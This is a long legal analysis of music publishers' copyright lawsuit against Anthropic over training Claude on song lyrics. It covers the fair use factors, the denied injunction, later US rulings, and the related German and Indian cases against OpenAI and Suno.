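In its Tennessee brief, Anthropic relied mainly on cases about intermediate copying, in which a company copies a work while developing a product that does not reproduce it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for example, the Ninth Circuit allowed a game developer to copy Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Courts have also allowed companies to copy images for a search engine and student essays for a plagiarism detector. Anthropic said it had done something similar when it broke the lyrics into tokens and used them to teach a model how language works. Courts call a use "transformative" when it gives the copied work a further purpose or different character, and a transformative use is more likely to be fair.

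The publishers described the same process as wholesale commercial copying. In their motion, as Anthropic quotes it, they called the lyrics "training fodder" and said the purpose of training was to provide their "original expression on demand". They also pointed out that Anthropic added no commentary or criticism. One precedent they cited was *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), in which a copy shop that sold students bound excerpts from books lost its fair use defense.

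Neither comparison fits well. The copy shop sold the excerpts themselves, whereas Claude's users mostly want something other than existing lyrics. Claude also differs from a plagiarism detector because it can write songs, while the detector doesn't write essays. *Sega* is closer because Accolade's games competed with Sega's, but Accolade needed to copy the software to discover technical requirements that copyright does not protect. Anthropic can argue that the patterns of language are unprotected too, though much of what a model learns from lyrics is how songwriters express themselves.

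The nature of the works favors the publishers, since lyrics are creative writing, though Anthropic noted that this factor seldom decides a case. On the amount copied, Anthropic admitted taking whole texts but argued that the test is whether it took more than its purpose required, and that a language model requires trillions of tokens. The need for so much text doesn't explain why a model needs these particular songs, except that a general-purpose model benefits from variety.

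The last factor is the effect on the market. The publishers said unlicensed training "threatens to stifle the burgeoning market" for lyrics as training input. Anthropic replied that the publishers were really complaining about not being paid for this use, which is true "of every single fair use case". If a court counted the unpaid fee as market harm, every copyright owner could prove harm just by asking for a fee. Two judges accepted a version of this argument seventeen months later.

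### The cost of an order and access to Claude

Anthropic told the Tennessee court that an injunction would disrupt its product development and competitive standing "at catastrophic cost". The publishers answered in September 2024 that a narrow order would protect their rights without unduly restricting the company, according to Mealey's. A supporting brief joined by the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for news and magazine publishers, argued that an order against future unauthorized copying would not harm Anthropic at all, according to the Alliance's *News Media Alliance joins brief supporting music publishers motion*.

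Both sides exaggerated. Anthropic was describing the publishers' original request, before they promised to leave released models alone. Even with that promise, filtering and checking a changing catalog would have cost Anthropic money, and it would have had to negotiate for licenses while under a court order.

Lee could have discounted some of the hardship to Anthropic if she had thought infringement likely. In *Disney v. VidAngel*, the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to the money VidAngel would lose by stopping conduct that was probably unlawful. That reasoning would not apply to the expense of working out which songs the publishers owned, or to the loss of songs that Anthropic was entitled to use.

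Anthropic said an injunction would harm the public interest by hampering access to a "highly useful, general-purpose technology". It quoted Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote in a separate opinion in the *Grokster* case that the law "leans in favor of protecting technology", though Grokster lost unanimously. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that a "hasty ruling" against training on particular categories of data would jeopardize many creative uses of AI. It asked the court to preserve "breathing space for AI innovation" during the lawsuit.

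The argument about access was much weaker against the renewed motion, because people could have kept using every version of Claude already released. They would have lost only whatever the next version gained from the publishers' lyrics. That is probably very little for most users, though people who write songs with Claude might notice the difference.

The publishers' supporters argued that enforcing copyright serves the public because it encourages people to create new work. Anthropic argued that fair use also encourages new work, by letting people build on what already exists. It added that if its training was fair use, there was no copyright to enforce. To choose between these positions, Lee would have had to predict whether the fair use defense would succeed.

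### Rights "that have not yet been established"

Lee mentioned fair use in her order when discussing the market for training licenses. In a passage that Barry Sookman reproduces, she called it "an open question" whether training generative AI on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use. She therefore thought the publishers were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market" before any court had settled whether they had a right to licensing fees, which is why she described their licensing rights as ones "that have not yet been established".

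Taken literally, Lee's remark would rule out most preliminary injunctions, because a plaintiff who asks for one has not yet established its rights. Under the *Winter* test, the judge instead predicts who will win. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit held that once a plaintiff shows it will probably prove infringement, the defendant must show that its fair use defense will probably succeed. Uncertainty about fair use could therefore have hurt Anthropic if Lee had reached the question of who would probably win, but she considered it as part of irreparable harm, where it counted against the publishers.

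The evidence helps explain Lee's remark. The publishers had not identified any license they had lost, so they could claim only fees from a new kind of customer. Lee could reasonably refuse an emergency order on that basis while their right to those fees was in serious doubt.

In February 2025, a month before Lee's ruling, Judge Stephanos Bibas had recognized such a market in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, where he decided that a company had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries. Anthropic's 2024 brief had cited his 2023 opinion in that case, in which he explained when training might be fair use and left the question for trial. ROSS's tool did not write new text, so Lee could still call the question open for generative AI.

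Both sides publicly acknowledged that Lee had left fair use undecided. An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was pleased she had refused a "disruptive and amorphous request for interim relief", and that it looked forward to explaining why training "aligns with fair use principles". The publishers emphasized in a statement to Music Business Worldwide that Lee had "explicitly declined to decide the fair use question". They said they expected a fuller record to support their claims and would pursue damages "vigorously".

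Brittain (2025) wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Wins Early Round in Music Publishers’ Copyright Case* that fair use would probably determine the outcome of the AI copyright lawsuits, but that Lee's opinion did not specifically address it, so summaries that describe the ruling as a fair use victory for Anthropic are wrong.

### Three later rulings on training licenses

Three courts have since considered whether a copyright owner can count lost training licenses as market harm. The first ruled on June 23, 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book authors' lawsuit. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", according to Sher Tremonte. He did not excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library, and the company later settled over them.

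Alsup assumed that a market for licensing books as training data could develop, but he held that such a market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit" (quoted in Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). On that view, losing training fees would not count as harm to the publishers, even if they could prove the exact amount they lost.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by thirteen authors over the company's Llama models. He held that whether a market for training licenses "exists or is likely to develop is irrelevant". He reasoned that counting the missing license fees as evidence against fair use would be circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. Alsup and Chhabria sat in the Northern District of California with Lee, but she does not have to follow either of them.

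The third ruling came on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld Bibas's decision in *ROSS*. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, so ROSS got training material from another company. That company used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The ruling covered 2,243 headnotes.

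The Third Circuit called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, just as Westlaw did. It found harm to Westlaw's existing business and to a potential market for licensing headnotes as training data. Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes for training, but the court held that this "does not disprove that a market exists to do so". It noted that Thomson Reuters used them to train its own AI products.

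That part of the ruling would help the publishers. In 2024 Anthropic argued that no market existed because the publishers could not name a language model developer that had licensed their lyrics. Under *ROSS*, the lack of such a license would not settle the matter. The publishers would still need evidence that a market was likely to develop, and they lack Thomson Reuters' advantage of training its own model on the material.

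The Third Circuit's reasoning about necessity also poses a problem for Anthropic. ROSS had relied on the intermediate copying cases, but the court limited them to copying needed to reach unprotected parts of a work. ROSS could have trained on the court opinions, which were freely available. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", the court wrote, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. Anthropic collected lyrics largely because gathering the web broadly was easier than leaving them out. It could reply that, unlike ROSS, it had no free substitute for modern lyrics.

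In footnote 7, however, the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which "cannot generate original expression", from generative models. The tool answered questions by finding existing passages from court opinions. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the court therefore did not decide whether training a model that writes new text is fair use. The decision does not bind Lee in any case, since appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit.

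The three rulings can be reconciled if, as Baker Botts suggests, courts treat the purpose of the use as a threshold question. If the training is transformative, the missing license fee may not count against fair use, as in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. If it isn't, a licensing market may help defeat the fair use defense, as in *ROSS*. The Third Circuit did not discuss circularity, perhaps because it had already found so little transformation.

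On this reading, Lee was right that a court must examine fair use before it can treat training fees as owed to the publishers. But under *ROSS*, a licensing market can also be part of the fair use analysis. The licensing deals she cited as a way to calculate damages could therefore help the publishers defeat Anthropic's main defense.

The publishers' best argument that this case resembles *ROSS* is that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, as licensed lyric sites do. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are different because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. Anthropic's best answer is that lyrics were a tiny part of the training data for a model that people use mostly for other things, whereas ROSS built its product to replace Westlaw.

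### The evidence gathered since the ruling

Many of these arguments depend on what people ask Claude to do, and Lee had little information about that in March 2025. The two evidence orders that Magistrate Judge van Keulen issued on the day of the injunction ruling helped provide more.

The six-month sample of prompts and outputs had to include records from before and after the lawsuit was filed, so the publishers could look for changes in Claude's behavior. Anthropic also had to keep each output with its prompt. Otherwise, the publishers might see a lyric without knowing whether someone had asked for it by name, asked for a new song, or tried to get past the guardrails.

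The search she set out in the other order, for song titles within 20 words of "lyrics", could not find every problem. For example, the Buddy Holly prompt that produced "American Pie" contained neither the title nor the word "lyrics". A random sample can include such conversations because nobody has to guess their wording in advance.

The sample had to be large because Claude may rarely reproduce lyrics. If it reproduced a protected lyric once in every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 50,000 would probably contain no examples. A sample of 5 million, the number Anthropic says it analyzed, would contain about 50, and the count would usually fall between 36 and 64. That is enough to estimate reasonably well how often Claude reproduces lyrics, but not to compare hundreds of individual songs.

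On March 26, 2025, Lee dismissed the publishers' two claims over users' infringement, and that October allowed amended versions to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Must Face Claims Over Users’ Song-Lyric Infringement* (2025). PayAuthors reported that, according to Anthropic, the publishers dropped those claims the night before the company filed its April 2026 brief.

Dropping the claims that held Anthropic responsible for its users' copying makes the remaining dispute over output riskier for the publishers. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the one who copies the lyrics. In Tennessee, it had compared Claude with the remote video recorder in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), where an appeals court held that customers, not the cable company, made the recordings. If Lee agrees, the publishers will have no claim left against Anthropic for that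 copying, though they could still use the outputs as evidence that the training was not fair use.

The publishers now cite internal records to support their account of why Anthropic trained on lyrics. They say in their July 2026 complaint, as reported by Music Business Worldwide, that co-founder Tom Brown once asked Claude for the lyrics to Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", one of the works they are suing over. They also allege that temporary workers hired to refine the models asked for the publishers' lyrics during development. In 2024 Anthropic had called any output of such lyrics "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'", but the publishers say these records prove that it was "a feature, not a bug".

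Brown's question is weak evidence of the company's purpose, because he may only have been curious or expected Claude to know a famous song. The workers' prompts could be much more important, depending on which answers the workers rewarded. If they preferred complete and accurate lyrics, they were training Claude to supply them, but if they preferred refusals, the prompts would support Anthropic's claim that it was trying to prevent copying.

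The complaint also gives more detail on the allegation that Anthropic chose a tool that stripped copyright information from its data. The publishers say that Kaplan and another co-founder, Ben Mann, debated the choice in June 2021, and that such information was called "useless junk" in internal conversations. The allegation matters most to the separate claim over copyright management information. By itself, it shows little about fair use, since a developer might remove notices because they repeat across millions of pages.

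### Market dilution

In *Kadrey*, Chhabria rejected the authors' argument about license fees but suggested that copyright owners could argue market dilution instead. He thought competition from AI-written works could count as harm even if none of those works copied protected text. He ruled for Meta because the authors had no meaningful evidence that AI-written works were diluting the market for their books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that he also expected copying protected works to train AI to be illegal in many cases and thought companies would generally need to pay for it.

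Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to too many competing books. Chhabria thought this comparison overlooked how much a language model can produce. His objection is strong, but Alsup could still answer that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. *ROSS* doesn't help Lee on this point because ROSS's tool generated no text that could flood a market.

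In music, the harm could occur through streaming royalties. Many services put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to each song's share of total plays. If *R* is the money in the pool, *s* is the number of plays for one song and *T* is the number for all songs, that song earns:

payment = R × s / T

Suppose the pool contains $100 million and listeners play songs 10 billion times. A song with 1 million plays earns $10,000. If AI-written songs add 500 million plays but bring in no new revenue, the same song earns about $9,524, nearly 5% less, even though people play it as often as before. If people also play it less often, its owners lose more.

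The publishers support this theory by citing how many new lyrics people ask Claude to write. At the hearing on October 21, 2026, their lawyer Matt Oppenheim said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics over six months, The Straits Times reported. That is about 650 a day. He said language models "could overwhelm the market with AI-generated content very easily".

The figure makes the theory more plausible than it was in *Kadrey* because it proves that people want Claude to write lyrics, but it doesn't prove that the publishers lost money. Someone who asks for a birthday verse probably won't put it on a streaming service, and a professional songwriter may use Claude's draft in a song that one of these publishers will own. The publishers need to know how many of the lyrics became released songs, how often those songs were played, and whether those plays reduced payments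 to human songwriters.

Universal told investors that AI was not materially reducing its royalties. That assurance helps Anthropic more here than it did on lyric licenses because, according to PayAuthors, Universal was speaking directly about "AI royalty dilution". Mehta also told Lee that Universal had called AI "overwhelmingly a net positive" for the music industry. Universal may have been talking about licensed AI products as well as unlicensed ones, and companies have reasons to reassure investors. Still, the assurance is hard to reconcile with telling a judge that dilution is serious.

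The choice of songs creates another difficulty for the publishers. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria thought AI-written books would probably do little harm to Agatha Christie's sales but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. Many of the songs in the lawsuit are famous ones by artists such as the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. On Chhabria's reasoning, unknown songwriters are more likely to suffer, so the publishers would have a stronger case with evidence about recent songs by writers still building an audience.

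But the publishers do not have to prove that these 499 songs alone made Claude a capable songwriter. Under the market factor, a court considers what would happen if the defendant's kind of copying became "unrestricted and widespread", as the trade groups emphasized in the brief that Pryor Cashman quotes. Lee would therefore have to consider the effect of many developers training on lyrics without permission, and Anthropic's point that the songs were a tiny fraction of its data is a much weaker answer to that.

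### The hearings of October 2026

Lee heard the two sides' requests for summary judgment in October 2026. After the daylong hearing on October 21, Atkins (2026) reported that Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defense, and that she asked how to "slice and dice" the case and questioned whether Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens the publishers' market. Atkins also reported that by October 30 Lee was calling Anthropic's arguments "slippery". A dismissal on November 4 concerned the publishers' second lawsuit, and Lee had not announced a decision in this one by early December. Her question about dividing the case suggests that she may separate training from output, or send some disputed facts to a jury. Another court may rule before she does, because OpenAI asked a New York court on September 4 to declare that its own training is fair use, according to The Rio Times.

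## When a court can order an AI developer to stop using a work

If Lee rejects Anthropic's fair use defense, the publishers can again ask her to bar training, this time through a permanent injunction. They would have proved infringement by then, but under *eBay* they would still have to show irreparable harm. Since March 2025, a Munich court has also granted two requests to restrain AI developers, and a Delhi court has refused one.

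### A permanent injunction over the 499 songs

If the publishers won, Lee could no longer object that their licensing rights had "not yet been established". What else they gained would depend on what she found unlawful. If she decided the training was fair use but some of Claude's output was not, she could bar only the output.

The problem of undefined works would mostly disappear too, because the judgment would concern 499 identified songs. The publishers might still ask the judge to protect their whole catalogs. *Walt Disney v. Powell*, the ruling on works outside the lawsuit, would help them more than it could in 2025, because they would have won their case, as Disney had. They would still need a list of their works and a workable way to update it.

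A final judgment would also end the stipulation on guardrails. Unless Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails permanently, Lee would have to consider the harm from Claude's output, which she did not have to do in 2025.

Lee's point that money could compensate the publishers would still apply. Their best answer is that they might have to sue again after each new version of Claude, because statutory damages do not grow with each new model. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2007), a federal judge in Los Angeles issued a permanent injunction against the file-sharing company StreamCast, partly because it had encouraged more infringement than it could pay for. That precedent is less useful to the publishers because Anthropic can pay.

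Lee could also order Anthropic to pay for future use instead of forbidding it. In the patent case *Paice v. Toyota* (2007), a trial judge refused to stop Toyota from selling infringing hybrid cars and set a royalty of $25 per car. The appeals court agreed that a judge may sometimes do this but wanted a better explanation of the rate. A similar order here would set a fee per song for each new model. That seems more likely than a ban, because the publishers have said they would allow training under a license. They could fairly object that a fee set by a judge would not let individual songwriters refuse.

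### The Munich order on nine songs

GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos", a hit for Helene Fischer, and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports.

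Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, but they disagreed about whether the finished models contained them. OpenAI said that the models held only statistical patterns and that users were responsible for the answers. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the judges relied on research into memorization and on a simple test in which ChatGPT, when asked for the words of a named song, returned large parts of them almost unchanged. Some answers contained invented lines, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognizable.

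The Munich court concluded that a model can contain a copy of a lyric even if it stores the words as probabilities. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the judges considered it sufficient that someone could retrieve the text from the model's parameters. They also refused to apply the German exceptions for text and data mining, which permit copying works to analyze them, because they reasoned that keeping the works inside a model went beyond analysis.

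The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also ordered the company to disclose how it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and held it liable for damages, with the amount to be set later. The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Lee had also rejected the publishers' complaint about distorted lyrics and missing credit, but under a different law and for lack of evidence.

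CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* describes the dispute as one about storage in the model and reproduction in its answers, and the order did not ban training. But the ban on storage goes further than the guardrails in the American case, because a filter can stop ChatGPT from showing a lyric without removing it from the parameters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need to combine filters with licenses or retraining. OpenAI could perhaps avoid the ban on storage by running its models outside Germany, but it would still have to keep the lyrics out of its answers.

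OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Hogan Lovells list the case as pending. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026), the company says the court misunderstood the technology because its models do not store copies that anyone can call up. That is true of most training text, but it does not explain how ChatGPT could recite these nine songs. Other courts may see the question differently. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images.

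### Why GEMA did not have to prove irreparable harm

Under section 97 of the German Copyright Act, a rights owner can demand a court order to stop an infringement if there is a risk that it will be repeated. Courts normally presume that risk from the infringement itself. The infringer can usually remove it only by promising to stop and agreeing to pay a penalty for any breach. The owner doesn't have to show that money would be inadequate, because the right to stop the infringement exists alongside the right to damages.

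German judges do have some discretion. Section 100 of the same law lets an infringer who was neither deliberate nor careless pay money instead, if an injunction would be disproportionate and the owner can reasonably be expected to accept payment. But the infringer has to justify this exception, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to justify the injunction.

GEMA also won its order after a full hearing. A plaintiff in Germany who wants an order sooner has to show urgency, and the Munich courts usually expect an application within about a month of learning of the infringement. The publishers tested Claude in June 2023 but didn't file their motion until November, so a Munich court might also have refused them an early order.

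Because the case was limited to nine songs, the court could check who owned each lyric, compare it with ChatGPT's answer and name it in the order. OpenAI then knew exactly which texts the order covered. But the order protects only those nine songs. GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 members, has to rely on the ruling to persuade OpenAI to license the rest.

### A German court applies *eBay* to training

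On July 31, 2026, the same court went further and restrained training in GEMA's lawsuit against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Suno not to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth in the United States to train a music model. Each breach can cost the company up to €250,000.

German judges could rule on copying in the United States because a special provision lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer before a single court. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* points out that publishers and record labels cannot use this provision. Universal therefore could not use it to take its complaint about Claude's training to Munich.

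The judges applied American law to the American training. They rejected Suno's fair use defense, mainly because its service produced recognizable versions of the songs, and then worked through the *eBay* test:

- On irreparable harm, they reasoned that nobody could undo the unlicensed use, and that GEMA could not know how many other infringing songs Suno had generated.
- Damages would cover only the past. A license also settles how long, where and for what purpose a company may use a song.
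- Suno could avoid the hardship of an injunction by taking the license that GEMA was willing to grant. It had also copied the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloading.
- The public would not lose access to the technology, because other companies could still offer music generators.

The reasoning on irreparable harm is the weakest part, because hardly any infringer can undo past copying. The argument would therefore justify an injunction in nearly every case, which is the result *eBay* was meant to prevent. The judges' concern about unknown songs is about Suno's output, and Anthropic would answer that its guardrails deal with that. The judges also noted that GEMA had not claimed statutory damages. Such damages would have undercut the argument that its loss was hard to calculate, and the publishers suing Anthropic can claim them.

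The point about license terms is more persuasive and matches what the Ninth Circuit said about the film studios' contracts in *Disney v. VidAngel*. Suno had also argued that the dispute was moot because it had finished training the models in question. The court replied that Suno had not clearly shown it would not use the songs again. An American plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer that releases a new model every few months.

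The evidence on ownership affected which remedies GEMA received. GEMA had no agreement on AI rights with one of the three writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". The other two authorized it to seek an injunction, so the court's injunction covered both songs, but the court granted GEMA's claims for damages and information only for the remaining four songs. Lee could not have made such distinctions for hundreds of thousands of unlisted songs.

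GEMA can enforce the four parts of the injunction before any appeal ends if it provides security of €150,000 for each. Enforcing the ban on American training may be hard, since US courts generally do not collect foreign fines and do not have to adopt foreign injunctions. Suno told Music Week that it was considering an appeal and that the court had mischaracterized its technology and US law (*GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*).

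### The request that failed in Delhi

Requests to stop training before trial remain rare, and no court appears to have granted one since Lee's ruling. The closest parallel is in India, where the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024 and asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order against storing or using its copyrighted works. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd V. OpenAI OPCO LLC* (2025) counts 32 hearings before Justice Amit Bansal, who refused the order on July 24, 2026. The request took twenty months to decide, longer than the publishers' motion.

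Unlike Lee, Bansal gave a provisional view on whether training was lawful. He held that OpenAI's temporary storage of ANI's articles probably fell within an Indian exception for private use, including research. That view does not bind the court at trial or cover pirated or paywalled material.

ANI's evidence of copying was weak. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that most of the articles ANI relied on dated from August and September 2024, after OpenAI had collected the training data for the models concerned. ChatGPT had probably found them online while answering. ANI had also told ChatGPT to reproduce articles exactly, but did not get a word-for-word copy. Bansal distinguished GEMA's case against OpenAI partly because ordinary prompts had produced the lyrics in that case.

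On harm, Bansal reasoned much as Lee had. ANI could not point to lost subscribers or syndication income. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that ANI had offered OpenAI a license for $7.5 million in October 2024, which Bansal took as proof that money could compensate it. In Munich, GEMA's willingness to license counted in favor of an injunction, because the judges thought it made one easier for Suno to bear. American judges could use either argument under *eBay*, but on a motion before trial the Delhi reasoning is closer to Lee's.

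ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, but had not. OpenAI had itself blocked ANI's site, which made the request less urgent. Music publishers have less control because their lyrics appear on sites they do not own. They can require licensed lyric sites to block crawlers, but crawlers can still collect unlicensed copies from fan pages.

Bansal thought an injunction would hurt millions of ChatGPT users and Indian AI development. But ANI's request was much broader than the music publishers' request. ANI's covered any use of its works through ChatGPT, while the publishers' would not have affected any released version of Claude. His public-interest reasoning would therefore count less against a request limited to future training.

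### Destroying files and destroying models

A plaintiff can also ask a court to make a developer destroy the copies it already has. The owners of the 274 Elvis Presley songs sued Anthropic on October 23, 2026. They want a permanent injunction, an account of the training data, and the destruction of unauthorized copies in datasets, servers and model weights. They list a registration number for every song.

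A US judge who finds infringement can order the destruction of the infringing copies and of articles that could be used to make more. The Presley owners could therefore adopt GEMA's argument and say that Claude's weights contain copies of their songs or, if that fails, argue that the weights are a device for making copies. The second argument also depends on output, because a model that cannot reproduce a song cannot be used to copy it.

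Even if the publishers succeed, the law lets the judge order some "other reasonable disposition" instead of destruction, which could mean letting Anthropic keep Claude with better filters. Anthropic cannot remove 274 songs from a finished model, so destroying the copies might mean destroying the model, along with everything it learned from other text. A judge seems unlikely to order that when the publishers value their own claim at $48.6 million. The Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models in 2021, but Everalbum had agreed to a settlement, and the case concerned the misuse of customers' photos.

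The Presley owners are not parties to the publishers' stipulation, so they have no agreed procedure for reporting failures of the guardrails. According to Fox Rothschild, the owners allege that Anthropic's filters cover only a narrow group of famous songs and that users can get around the filters by rewording a prompt. If the owners can prove this, they will be able to argue more convincingly than the publishers could in 2025 that stopping the training is the only reliable protection.

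Destroying files is much easier to justify. Anthropic agreed to it in the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on July 20, 2026. The company must destroy the pirated books it downloaded and any copies made from them, according to Sher Tremonte. It did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude. Deleting the files does not change what existing models learned, but it prevents Anthropic from using those copies to train future models.

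The authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of their books. They can still sue over Claude's output or anything the company does in future. Martínez-Olguín thought the payment was fair because the authors might have lost at trial. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026) quotes her as saying that a loss would have "left the class with no recourse".

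The settlement comes to about $3,000 per book for roughly 482,000 books, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). At that rate, the 499 songs would bring the publishers about $1.5 million. The figure is a poor guide to what a lyric is worth because it reflects piracy rather than the value of a training license. Anthropic could still cite it to show that parties can put a price on copying by an AI developer.

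### What a stronger motion would contain

A publisher seeking a preliminary injunction in the United States today should begin with a fixed list of registered works, a notice process for additions that the judge approves, and a specified filter for the developer to run. The motion should include an expert's estimate of what the filter would cost. The estimate would help the judge weigh hardship and set the security that federal rules normally require from a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction. This money compensates the defendant if the injunction proves to have been a mistake. A narrow order with a known cost would need a smaller sum than an order covering an unknown number of songs.

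The publisher would also need evidence of a specific lost deal. But if it lost only a fee, the judge could order Anthropic to pay it, as Bansal's treatment of ANI's offer suggests. An exclusive training license might be better evidence. If a publisher had promised one developer that no other company would train on a group of songs for two years, Anthropic would break that exclusivity by training on them, even if Claude never showed users any of the lyrics. The publisher could document the harm with the contract and a complaint from the licensed developer. Damages might still cover a reduced fee, but they could not restore the exclusive period.

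The publisher would also have to act quickly, ideally before the developer starts its next training run. If the evidence of harm were strong enough, the judge would then have to predict whether the training would be found to be fair use. A publisher that lost on that point would have given the developer a favorable opinion to cite in negotiations with every other rights holder.
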